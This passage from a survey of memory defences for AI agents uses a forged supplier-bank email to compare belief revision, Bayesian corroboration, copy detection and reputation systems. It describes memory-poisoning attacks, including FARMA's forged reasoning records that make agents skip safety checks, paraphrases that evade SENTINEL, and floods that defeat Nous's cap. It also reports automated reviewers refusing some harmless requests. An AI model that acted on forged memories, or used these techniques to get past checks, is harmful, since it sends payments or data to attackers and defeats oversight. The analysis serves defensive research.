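A memory system could combine the strengths of each method by letting every source move a claim's rank only once. One mailbox could then lower 9920 from rank 3 to rank 2, but further emails from it would have no effect. The system would need to detect when several addresses, documents or notes come from the same source. It would also need to determine how much weight each source deserves, which is as much a question of probability as of logic.

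### A graph memory built on AGM

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies AGM directly to an agent's memory. The system, Kumiho, stores each memory as an item with a series of versions that nobody can edit. A movable tag marks the current one. When the email about 9920 arrives and the agent accepts it, Kumiho makes three changes:

1. It creates a new version of the supplier's account, ending in 9920.
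2. It links the new version to the old one to show that it supersedes it.
3. It moves the tag "current" to the new version.

The agent's ordinary searches no longer return 4471, but the old version stays in the graph, where a person can inspect it or make it current again. This is an advantage over consolidation that overwrites the old number.

Park treats the tagged contents as a belief base and argues that revision satisfies five of the basic postulates: Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. Closure doesn't apply to a belief base. Whether Kumiho also satisfies the two supplementary postulates remains open. Its contraction violates Recovery by design, but Park claims that it satisfies Relevance and Core-Retainment, two conditions meant to prevent needless losses.

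Kumiho's revision operation satisfies the Success postulate by construction, because the new version contains the new claim and the tag points to that version. This is a weakness for unvetted email, since the operation is guaranteed to accept whatever claim the email makes. Kumiho can record what a version was derived from, but the revision operation doesn't check that record before moving the tag.

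Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because Kumiho's formal model treats stored facts as independent units that can never contradict each other. "The supplier's account is 4471" and "the supplier's account is 9920" count as consistent. If the agent files the email under a new item, such as "supplier bank update", both numbers stay current and the postulate still holds. The agent therefore has to notice the conflict itself. Park acknowledges that the agent has to choose the right item to revise and may file the same belief under different names.

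The argument that Kumiho satisfies Relevance also has a gap. Relevance allows contraction to remove a belief only if that belief helps to imply the one the agent is giving up, but Kumiho removes whole versions. If one version holds both "bills monthly" and "account ends 9920", withdrawing the account number also removes the billing schedule, even though the schedule does nothing to imply the account number. Park concedes in the proof that restoring such a belief wouldn't bring back the withdrawn one, but treats their presence in the same version as a sufficient connection. Sharing a version doesn't satisfy the postulate, and Core-Retainment fails on the same example. Storing one claim per item, which Kumiho allows, would fix both failures.

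The software passed all 49 of Park's test scenarios, which covered the seven postulates and included rapid series of revisions and long chains of dependent memories. These tests check whether the program follows its specification, so they can't show whether the specification suits an agent that anyone can message. On LoCoMo-Plus, a recall test of whether an agent remembers relevant constraints when a question doesn't mention them directly, Kumiho scored 93.3 per cent, against 45.7 per cent for the best earlier result. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, they got scores in the mid-80s.

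On another benchmark, Kumiho correctly declined to answer 97.5 per cent of adversarial questions. Park attributes this to the graph containing no fabricated information, which leaves the model nothing false to draw on. That condition would no longer hold after a successful poisoning attack, which would put false information in the graph.

### Where the orderings come from

Each of these repairs requires the designer to provide an entrenchment ordering, a set of core beliefs, a set of credible sentences, a map of each source's expertise or a table of ranks. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) find that AGM offers limited guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts. They also note that exact revision is co-NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method for it is known.

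Ranking theory has a similar practical limit. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) points out that ranking theory needs a rank for every possible state of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts already give more than a million states, so a practical system has to work from a manageable number of rules.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that the beliefs of an agent built on a language model may be spread across stored memories, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters. This makes revision harder, because revising the entry for the supplier's account does not change an old summary, and the agent may still act on that summary.

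Source labels can supply part of the missing ordering. Suppose the lowest-trust rule sets the strength of each chain of reasoning, and a claim is as entrenched as its strongest supporting chain. In a consistent store, this ordering follows the rule that a consequence is at least as entrenched as whatever implies it, because any chain that supports the premise also supports the consequence. A number from the company's supplier register would outrank one from an email, so semi-revision would reject 9920.

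But labels sort sources only into broad classes. They don't distinguish a supplier that has sent accurate notices for ten years from one that first wrote last week, because both are labeled as outside email. They also don't determine how many reports from a lower class should outweigh one from a higher class, if any number should. The starting rank of 3 in the worked example is also arbitrary, because ranking theory gives no reason to prefer 3 to 30 for an account with thirty cleared payments.

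## Corroboration and how many agreeing sources are enough

Probability theory weighs a report by how much more often such reports arrive when the claim is true than when it is false. A company can estimate this ratio, which makes probability theory less arbitrary than ranking theory. The same calculation shows how much corroboration a claim needs, and why ten agreeing reports may provide no more evidence than one.

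### The odds calculation

Let $H$ be the claim that the supplier now uses account 9920, and let $e$ be a report of it. By the same odds form of Bayes' rule that applied earlier to an email's wording, the report multiplies the claim's odds (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\neg H \mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \neg H)}$$

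The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is the weight of the report. When several reports are independent, the agent multiplies the odds by each report's ratio. Reports are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, one report doesn't help you predict another.

Suppose the agent starts by giving the new account a probability of 0.2, and each independent report is four times likelier if the account really has changed:

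| Independent reports of 9920 | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 256 to 1 | 0.996 |

A threshold of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so it takes four reports. The $50,000 invoice needed about 99.5 per cent, or 200 to 1, which takes a fifth. In general, the agent needs the smallest whole number $n$ for which

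$$n \geq \frac{\log(\text{required odds} \,/\, \text{starting odds})}{\log \Lambda}.$$

Better sources quickly reduce the number needed. Louck's gate accepts two independent trusted sources, which would be enough for this invoice if each report were at least 29 times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A report of 4471 from a source as good as those in the table would divide the odds by four. The finance manager's approval remains a separate requirement.

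### What a copy is worth

When a second report arrives, its ratio has to take the first one as given:

$$\Lambda_2 = \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, H)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, \neg H)}$$

If a colleague forwards the supplier's email without checking it, the forwarded text is the same whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.50. Nine more emails from the same forger would not change the probability either.

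Many reports are neither independent nor pure copies. Two colleagues may have spoken to the same person at the supplier but also looked at different documents. A common heuristic converts $n$ such reports into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the reports, leaving aside the agreement that comes from their all being right. Ten reports at $r = 0.5$ count as about 1.8, which would raise the agent's confidence from 0.20 to about 0.76. As $n$ grows, the effective number of reports approaches $1/r$. At $r = 0.5$ that limit is 2, so no number of such reports would raise the agent's confidence above 0.80.

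The formula comes from statistics, where it gives the number of independent measurements whose average would be as precise as the average of the correlated ones. For yes-or-no claims it is only a rough guide, and the number it gives can be too low. Suppose six of the ten reports are an email and five forwarded copies of it, and the other four are independent. The average correlation between pairs is one third, which gives an effective number of 2.5. But if the software can identify the five copies, it can discard them and keep five independent reports.

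### Finding the copies

Researchers in data management have worked on this problem, which they call truth discovery, since websites began to copy facts from each other. The task is to decide which of several conflicting values is right when nobody knows in advance which sources to trust. *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) defines a site as trustworthy if it provides many true facts, and a fact as likely to be true if trustworthy sites provide it. This definition is circular, so the paper solves it by repeated calculation.

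Such a scheme can fail when sources copy from one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, which is wrong about three people. A majority vote among all five sources gets those three people wrong. Weighting the sources by accuracy makes the result worse, because the third and fourth sources agree with the majority most often and so look the most accurate.

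Their way of detecting copies rests on shared mistakes. There is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often give the same right answer, but they will rarely make the same error. In odds form, their formula is

$$\text{odds of copying} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \left(1 + \frac{c\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t} \times \left(1 - c + \frac{cn}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f} \times (1-c)^{k_d}$$

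where $\alpha$ is the initial probability that one source copies from the other, $c$ is the share of its values that a copier copies, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of possible wrong values. The exponents count the items on which the two sources share a true value ($k_t$), share a false one ($k_f$) or differ ($k_d$). With $c = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, each item changes the odds as follows:

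| The two sources give | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same true value | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | Multiplied by about 400 |
| Different values | Divided by 5 |

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the first two sources in the example, which share three true values and differ on two, have about a 2 per cent chance of being linked. The third and fourth share three false values, so copying is almost certain. The fourth source gets a fifth of a vote, because a copier may have found one value in five for itself. The fifth copies from the same group and gets a twenty-fifth of a vote. Together, the three sources that give the false value count for 1.24 votes, while the true value gets nearly two.

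The calculation depends on which values are false, which is also what it is meant to determine. The algorithm therefore starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate, then estimates copying, values and accuracy in turn, repeating until the results settle. It has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a widely copied error wins the first vote, and the copiers then appear to share only true values.

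In *Data Fusion* (2015), the same three researchers report testing the method on 877 online bookstores. They compared the stores' author lists with the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right list for 71 per cent of the books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, discounting copies raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores got 58 per cent right, so being copied often was a poor sign of quality. The full method took about three minutes, compared with a fifth of a second for the simple vote. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) also reports that copy detection was slow, although a copy-aware method had the highest precision on its flight data.

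Emails in an accounts inbox rarely overlap enough for this comparison. The bookstore study compared only pairs of stores with at least ten books in common, whereas two emails about the supplier may have only one number in common. A forger could also include correct invoice numbers and delivery dates in emails from both mailboxes, and agreement on correct details would hardly suggest that the emails came from the same source.

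The reasoning behind the formula is still useful. Two people who independently mistype an account number will almost never type the same wrong one. So if two emails both give 9920, either the number is right or the emails have a common origin. The company then has to rule out a common origin, for example by getting the second report from a call to a phone number it already had on file.

### Why the agent's own notes don't count

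An agent's restatements are copies too, and the software can find them without statistics if it links each memory to the ones it came from. It can then trace these links back and count the original messages instead of the entries. A note about account 9920, a supplier profile that includes the account and the log of a payment to it would count as one source, the email they all came from.

The logged payment is a real event in the outside world, but it is very weak evidence that 9920 is the supplier's account. A payment to a thief's account would clear just as readily, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A reminder from the supplier that the invoice is still unpaid would be much stronger evidence, and it would count against 9920.

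### When Bayesian memory helps

Singh, in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested whether this kind of calculation improves an agent's memory in practice. The test system, Nous, is the one that caps a report's reliability according to its channel. For each attribute, such as the supplier's account, it stores a probability for every candidate value. A report with reliability $r$ changes these probabilities in proportion to the following likelihoods, where $|V|$ is the number of candidates:

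$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} r & \text{for the reported value} \\ \dfrac{1-r}{|V|-1} & \text{for each other value} \end{cases}$$

The Bayesian update made no useful difference on LoCoMo, an ordinary benchmark of conversational memory. Singh used 385 questions about three of its long conversations to compare the update with a rule that keeps the latest value. A judge model scored the Bayesian version at 69.6 per cent and the simple rule at 72.5. On a stricter measure based on word overlap, they scored 36.8 and 36.3.

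Singh gives two reasons. First, most facts in such conversations come up once or don't alternate between values, so there is little conflict to resolve. Second, Nous gave every report the same reliability, which makes the update behave much like a rule that follows recent reports. With $r$ fixed at 0.99, an agent that was 98 per cent sure of 4471 would favour 9920 after a single email.

The advantage appeared when reports differed in reliability. Singh had a model estimate reliability from the wording, so that "I think" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. Singh also built 60 scenarios in which an attribute changed or people made conflicting statements about it. The table shows how often each method named the current value.

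| Method | Confident statements are usually right | Confident statements are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nous with estimated reliabilities | 100% | 0% |
| A language model that reads every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Latest value | 67% | 42% |
| Most frequent value | 46% | 50% |

Singh wrote the scenarios so that confidence matched truth in the first column and ran opposite to it in the second. The perfect score therefore shows that the update works when it is given good reliabilities, but not how often they can be inferred from wording in real conversations.

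An attacker can make a false memory sound corroborated by writing that it has been confirmed. Singh wrote false memories in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the model gave them an average reliability score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions.

The cap removes this advantage. In the test where 50 false reports failed to overturn four trusted ones, the attacker's channel was capped at 0.2, and no attack succeeded in 400 trials at each setting. A rule that kept the latest value failed after one false report, and a majority vote still worked after three but failed at ten.

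This protection also hindered true corrections. When Singh sent them through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, average accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100 to 54 per cent, and to 21 per cent where there was most noise. A supplier that really had changed banks but could only send emails would have the same problem. The result also depends on correct ceilings, which Singh assigned by hand. When the false report passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's ceiling, the attack succeeded every time.

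### A weakness in the cap

Singh reports that the cap holds against any number of reports from a channel with a ceiling of 0.5 or less. The published likelihood supports that only when there are two candidate values. The ratio for a report against any one rival is

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/(|V|-1)} = \frac{r\,(|V|-1)}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 0.2$ with two candidates, the ratio is 0.25, so each report counts against the value reported. The ratio rises to 1.25 with six candidates, and each report then counts in favour. Reports count in favour when $r > 1/|V|$, the same condition Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use to separate good sources from bad ones.

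With six candidates, a flood can therefore succeed if it is large enough. Suppose 4471 and 9920 start with equal odds, and four reports with a reliability of 0.9 support 4471. Each has a ratio of 45, so together they multiply the odds of 4471 by about 4.1 million. Fifty reports of 9920, with a ratio of 1.25 each, multiply its odds by only about 70,000, but 69 are enough to overtake 4471. The attacker may also be able to add the extra candidates by sending a few emails that mention other account numbers, because Nous adds each new value it finds in a report to the list.

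When there are only two candidates, a low-trust report counts against the account it names, so an attacker can also discredit the true account by repeating it. Four reports trusted at 0.9 favour 4471 by 6,561 to 1, but each email from the attacker saying that the supplier still uses 4471 divides those odds by four. After seven such emails, the agent would favour 9920.

Both problems follow from the formula, although Singh's experiments didn't test for them. Setting the ceiling on the likelihood ratio would avoid them. A report from an unknown sender would then have a ratio of 1, however many candidates there were. It could prompt the agent to ask somebody, but it couldn't raise or lower the agent's belief.

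### BeliefMem's noisy-OR rule

Liao and colleagues combine reports differently in BeliefMem, their system for keeping several possible conclusions in memory. When a new observation supports a conclusion with probability $p$, the system applies a rule called noisy-OR:

$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the strength of the new evidence, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. The rule treats each report as a separate chance to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if every report fails. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares this rule, using a strength of 0.7 for each report, with the earlier odds calculation.

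| Reports of 9920 | Odds calculation | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The columns look alike, but noisy-OR has no place for a starting probability, so even an unlikely claim gets a score of 0.7 or more from one email. Noisy-OR also treats evidence as neutral only when $\Delta = 0$. A rumour that is just as common when the claim is false should leave the odds unchanged, but noisy-OR raises the score each time the rumour is repeated. If each repetition has a strength of 0.1, a conclusion that starts at 0.7 passes 0.95 after 18 repetitions.

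When an observation supports a competing conclusion, BeliefMem sets the old conclusion's score to 0.25, whatever it was before. If thirty confirmations had raised account number 4471 to 0.99, one email giving 9920 instead would drop it to 0.25, and 9920 would enter at 0.7 or above. The system archives the old score and can show the agent both account numbers, so the evidence for 4471 isn't lost. But an agent that chose the number with the higher score would use the one from the latest email.

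Liao and colleagues state that these scores are for ranking and updating and are not calibrated probabilities, so a company shouldn't compare them with a threshold such as 99.5 per cent. The scores ranked ordinary memories well. On LoCoMo, the true conclusion came to have the highest score in 87.7 per cent of cases as evidence accumulated. When the researchers planted wrong conclusions in an agent's memory for simulated household tasks, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory without probabilities. The later observations in that test included noise, but no attacker was repeating the wrong conclusions.

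On LoCoMo, replacing the probabilistic memory with an ordinary one cut BeliefMem's score from 42.4 to 22.6, which seems to conflict with Singh's finding. But Mem0, an ordinary memory system, scored 35.2 in the same comparison, so the replacement probably removed more than the probabilities. Singh changed only the update rule, so Singh's experiment is the better test of whether the arithmetic itself helps.

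### Consensus among stored memories

An agent can also look for agreement among the memories it already has. A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, does this when the agent retrieves them. According to *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version, A-MemGuard works out the reasoning each record would lead to, measures how far that reasoning departs from the consensus, and stores a lesson about the outliers. If five notes about the supplier lead to a payment into 4471 and a sixth leads to 9920, the sixth is the outlier.

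*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95 per cent of attacks but slows the system by about 15 per cent. *MEMSAD* (2026) notes that the extra work recurs with every query and grows with the number of memories retrieved.

*SMSR* (2026) tested a related check, which compares the model's answers with and without its memories and ignores the memories if the two differ. A single planted record succeeded in 3.8 per cent of 450 trials. The questions were about a company's internal policies, which the model couldn't have known, so the check always flagged the planted answer. A genuine account number would presumably fail the check too, since the model doesn't know the supplier's bank details without its memories.

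A consensus check also needs more than one record to compare. The version in *MemForm* skips the check when there is only one, as happens after a consolidation pass merges everything about the supplier into a single note. When the supplier really does change accounts, the check has the opposite problem, because the first record of the new account will always be the outlier.

### Forged records that create a consensus

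Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, built an attack that supplies its own majority. FARMA forges records of the agent's past reasoning, so that the agent believes it has already done a safety check. The attacker needs to be able to write to memory, for instance through a compromised plugin, and proceeds in two stages:

1. The attacker adds three records in the style of the agent's own log. In a medical system, one might state that an earlier component has validated the patient data and that another check is unnecessary. The attacker also labels the records as verified and as coming from the agent.
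2. The attacker adds further records that cite the earlier ones, such as a log entry "consistent with" a stated number of previous runs. The tests used ten rounds of this.

In the supplier example, an attacker might forge one record saying that somebody had confirmed 9920 by phone and twelve more saying that payment runs had relied on that confirmation. All thirteen records come from the same attacker, so they count once in the odds calculation. A-MemGuard compares records without checking whether they are independent, so here the genuine record becomes the outlier.

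In the medical task, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. A version of A-MemGuard that used a language model as judge did no better. A-MemGuard cut the attack's success from 52 to 46 per cent in a question-answering task and from 48 to 38 per cent in a shopping task, but both differences are small enough to be chance. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeded less often in these two tasks because the agent could also see current evidence, such as search results or product listings. An agent that sees only the forged phone confirmation, like the medical agent, has no such evidence to check it against.

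Their proposed defence, SENTINEL, filters records through five layers. The first four look for suspicious words, sources and patterns, and stopped none of the FARMA attacks on their own. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, scores each record on five signs of forgery:

- an outside source that writes like the agent's internal log
- a claim of more previous runs than the store contains
- many stock phrases such as "established pattern"
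- a perfect success record over a large number of runs
- an opening that matches a known template

The guard rejects a record whose average score exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three signs to be present. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to zero in the medical and shopping tasks and to 6 per cent in question answering. It rejected none of 326 genuine records.

But the attacker writes the text that SENTINEL inspects. Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL did not significantly protect against a paraphrased attack. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the forgeries to avoid the listed signs, and its first rewrite got past SENTINEL on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In their main tests, forgeries reworded by hand succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on both models, whether or not SENTINEL was running. SENTINEL also blocked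 a third of legitimate shortcuts, because the test included genuine records written in the style of an audit log.

In Rahman and Kim's alternative, which ignores the memory's wording, trusted software keeps a separate log and adds an entry only when a safety step runs. If the agent tries to skip the step because its memory shows that the step is complete, the software looks for a matching entry about the same subject. If it finds none, it makes the agent carry out the step. In 300 trials with reworded forgeries on each of three models, no attack succeeded, and the software never blocked a skip that was supported by a genuine entry.

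The log is the kind of second source that the odds calculation requires, because an attacker who can write to memory can't write to the log. It covers only the decisions that developers connect to it, and its entries don't expire. In the supplier's case, the log could prove that the agent's software placed a call about 9920, but whether the person who answered worked for the supplier would depend on where the phone number came from.

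## Reputation systems and trust earned from a track record

The corroboration arithmetic requires a reliability value for every source. Singh assigned the ceilings in Nous by hand, but a company can instead use each source's reputation, computed from how its earlier claims turned out. Online auction sites were the first websites to compute reputations, so that strangers could decide whether to trade with each other.

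### Turning a record into a number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from a simple model. A source has some unknown probability of behaving well, and before anyone has dealt with it, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, the expected probability that the next outcome will be good is

$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

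A source with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 0.8. The added 1 and 2 stop a short record from producing certainty, so a single good outcome gives 0.67 instead of 1. Reaching the 99.5 per cent required for the $50,000 invoice takes roughly 200 good outcomes without a failure, or more than sixteen years of monthly notices.

A claim can add to a source's track record only if the agent later finds out whether it was true. If a supplier emails delivery dates, for example, the warehouse can record whether the truck came on those dates. The resulting score measures how well the supplier predicts deliveries, so it is weak evidence of whether the supplier's emails about bank accounts are true.

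Because behaviour can change, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the software multiplies its totals of good and bad outcomes by $\lambda$. Suppose a source behaves well 20 times and then badly five times. The totals are 20 and 5 without forgetting, but 5.19 and 4.10 with a factor of 0.9.

| | Score after 20 good outcomes | Score after 5 bad ones |
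|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.95 | 21/27 = 0.78 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.91 | 6.19/11.28 = 0.55 |

The faster reaction also limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.9, $r$ can never exceed 10, so even a source that never fails can't score above 11/12, or 0.92. A score of 0.995 requires a factor of at least 0.995, and with that factor the five bad outcomes still leave the source at 0.77.

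ElSalamouny et al. (2009) note that the beta model represents a party's behaviour by a fixed probability. This assumption fails when a criminal steals a supplier's mailbox, because the behaviour behind the address can change immediately. The criminal inherits the supplier's whole record, so the theft itself doesn't change the score.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow feedback to be weighted, for example by transaction value. If the agent counts each past invoice as a fraction of the $50,000 now at stake, twenty honest invoices for $100 give $r = 0.04$, and the score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. This weighting prevents a fraudster from building a good reputation cheaply through small sales.

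Second-hand reports count for less than direct experience. If a colleague who has made eight good referrals and no bad ones reports ten good dealings with a new supplier, Jøsang and Ismail's discounting formula reduces those ten to four.

### EigenTrust

Discounting requires a reputation for whoever gives the report, and that reputation may itself depend on other reports. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, dealt with this circularity in file-sharing networks, where computers called peers exchange files directly and some of them send fakes. Their algorithm has three steps:

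1. Each peer $i$ takes the number of good files it has received from each other peer $j$ and subtracts the number of bad ones. Negative results become zero.
2. It divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives the share of its trust, $c_{ij}$, that it places in peer $j$. The shares add up to 1, so a peer can't gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.
3. The network passes trust along these shares again and again until the totals settle. In each round, a fixed fraction $a$ goes to a few peers that the designers trusted from the start:

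$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the current trust in peer $i$, and $p_j$ is zero for every peer that the designers didn't choose.

The fraction $a$ is what defeats a group of peers that vouch only for each other. Suppose honest peers place a share $x$ of their trust in such a group, which never passes any back out. The group's share $m$ of all trust then settles at

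$$\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac{(1-a)\,x}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $x = 0.01$, the group ends up with about 8 per cent of the trust. With $a = 0$, the group would end up with all the trust, because trust would enter the group and never leave.

In a simulation where 40 per cent of peers were hostile and worked together, EigenTrust reduced the share of downloads that were fake from about 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. Honest peers' mistakes alone produced about 5 per cent. Attackers did better when they also sent genuine files. In a network where hostile peers did so half the time, 28 per cent of downloads were fake.

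In the most efficient attack, some peers sent only genuine files and used the trust they earned to vouch for partners that sent only fakes. The group needed about 400 genuine uploads to achieve 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every peer sent both kinds of file.

A company's agent might start out trusting only the finance manager and the supplier register. Ten unknown suppliers that recommended each other would then gain no trust until a source the agent already trusted recommended one of them.

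### Credit for edits that survive

Ratings are hard to collect, since many people don't bother to give them and few like to give bad ones. Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, compute reputation from edits instead of ratings. Authors gain reputation when later authors keep their edits and lose it when others soon undo them.

The slide presentation *Content-Driven Author Reputation and Text Trust for the Wikipedia* explains how to test whether an author's reputation predicts the survival of their edits, by correlating their reputation at the time of each edit with how well the edit survives. Reputation depends only on events before the edit and survival only on events after it, so the two can't correlate just because they use the same events.

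When a passage survives on Wikipedia, that is evidence of its accuracy because other people read the page and could have changed it. An agent's memory has few such readers, so a naive reputation system would credit a note about account 9920 for every consolidation pass it survived, even if nobody had checked it. A memory system should count only the times someone with separate evidence examined the claim and kept it.

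### How attackers exploit a record

An attacker can pose as many sources at once. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in 2002 and showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. EigenTrust is vulnerable because it chooses a peer with no trust for 10 per cent of downloads, so that newcomers can earn some. An attacker who creates thousands of peers can take over nearly all of those downloads and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring each one to solve a puzzle that computers of the time couldn't solve.

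Someone with a bad record can also abandon it. Under the beta formula, a source with five bad outcomes scores 0.14, but it can return to 0.5 by opening a new mailbox. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in 2001 that where people can easily take new names, a community has to treat all newcomers with suspicion, or cheats will keep coming back under new ones. This suspicion hurts honest newcomers. They considered two remedies, entry fees and identifiers that each person can obtain only once. An agent that handles payments should therefore give a new sender no authority, even though a score of 0.5 may look neutral.

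The third weakness is that someone can earn trust and then betray it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through. A fraudster's reputation is highest just before the fraud, and the score falls only after the victim has lost the money and reported the fraud.

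A rare harmful file hardly affects a source's score. A source that sends 99 good files and one virus scores 0.98. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address such a peer.

### A betrayal test in agent memory

*SuperLocalMemory* applies reputation to agents that write to a shared store. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, and every signal about its behaviour changes the score:

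$$t_{\text{new}} = t + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of signals so far, so each new signal changes the score less as the history grows. The signal $\delta$ is +0.01 for consistent writes, +0.015 when a recalled memory proves correct, −0.02 for contradictory writes, and −0.03 for flagged content. Once an agent's score falls below 0.3, the software stops it from writing or deleting memories.

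The betrayal test used a different formula, a beta score that starts at 0.67. One agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for the next 100. Its score fell 72 per cent, from 0.902 to 0.249, which was enough to block it. Counting every operation equally would have left the score at about 0.50, so the tested version must have given more weight to bad behaviour.

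This test shows that a long run of recognised bad writes can get an agent blocked, but a thief needs only one bad write to succeed. Under the published update rule, one contradictory write after 100 signals lowers the score by 0.01, and it would take about 84 such writes to bring an agent's score from 1.0 to below 0.3. A blocked agent that can reconnect under a new name also starts again at 1.0.

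The software also has to detect bad writes. A forged notice about 9920 and a genuine one would both contradict the stored 4471, so if the software penalised every contradiction, an honest agent would lose trust for reporting a real change.

The simulated attacker also made no attempt to protect its score. Hazard and Singh (2009) propose judging reputation systems by how they respond to an agent that plans its behaviour to maximise its gain. Such an agent would notice that two consistent writes offset one contradictory write, and could keep to that ratio indefinitely.

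The supplier example shows a more basic problem. An honest agent that believes the forged email will write "9920" to the store, and the entry will carry the high score the agent has earned, because the score reflects the agent's record, not the email's reliability.

### Endorsing an exact value

PerMIT, the system that Jiang and colleagues designed, attaches trust to the exact value instead of the writer. It divides the work between two models. A reader model searches untrusted memories but can't call tools. The main agent can call tools but never sees untrusted text. It receives only a handle, a meaningless reference such as "item 3", for whatever the reader finds. A payment would go as follows:

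1. The reader finds "9920" in the stored email, and the agent receives a handle for it.
2. The agent asks the payment tool to use the account behind the handle.
3. The gate stops the call and shows a reviewer the exact characters, their source and the user's original instruction.
4. If the reviewer accepts, the software makes the payment and saves a trusted copy of "9920" for use with that tool. The original stays untrusted. If the reviewer refuses, the software makes no payment.

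Jiang and colleagues also prove that if two runs have the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted memories, the agent behaves the same in both as long as the gate's displays and the reviewer's decisions match. A planted memory can therefore influence the agent only through what the reviewer sees and decides.

PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction to send the user's private information to an attacker in a later session. Without a defence, attacks succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time on the four main models. With a language model as the reviewer, PerMIT let no attacks through. Even with a gate that approved everything, only 0 to 10 per cent of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from hiding untrusted text from the agent. The benchmark has only 20 test cases per memory design, so the true success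 rate could exceed 10 per cent even where no attack succeeded in the test.

The automated reviewers also refused harmless requests. Models that reviewed their own requests refused 9 to 14 per cent of the harmless ones, and two small reviewer models refused 8 to 32 per cent. A human reviewer could do better, but may start approving requests without reading them if there are too many.

### Sharing endorsements

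PerMIT can reduce the number of reviews by letting users rely on each other's decisions. A user publishes an approved item, and others review it when they first want to use it. Each certified identity can endorse the exact text once, for one tool. When $N$ identities have endorsed it for the same tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users don't need to review it before using it with that tool.

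One rejection freezes promotion and puts a warning on the item. The item stays in the shared memory, because otherwise attackers could remove good entries just by rejecting them. The dispute goes to a panel of the next $k$ eligible people who try to use the item and haven't judged it before. If $m$ of them accept the item, the freeze ends, although the item still needs its $N$ endorsements. If $m_{\text{rej}}$ reject it, the system removes it from the shared memory. The main tests used $N = 10$, $k = 31$, $m = 20$ and $m_{\text{rej}} = 12$. With these values, a full panel always reaches exactly one of the two outcomes, because 20 or more acceptances leave at most 11 rejections, and fewer than 20 leave at least 12.

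### The promotion bound

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that a poisoned item becomes community-confirmed in a single attempt:

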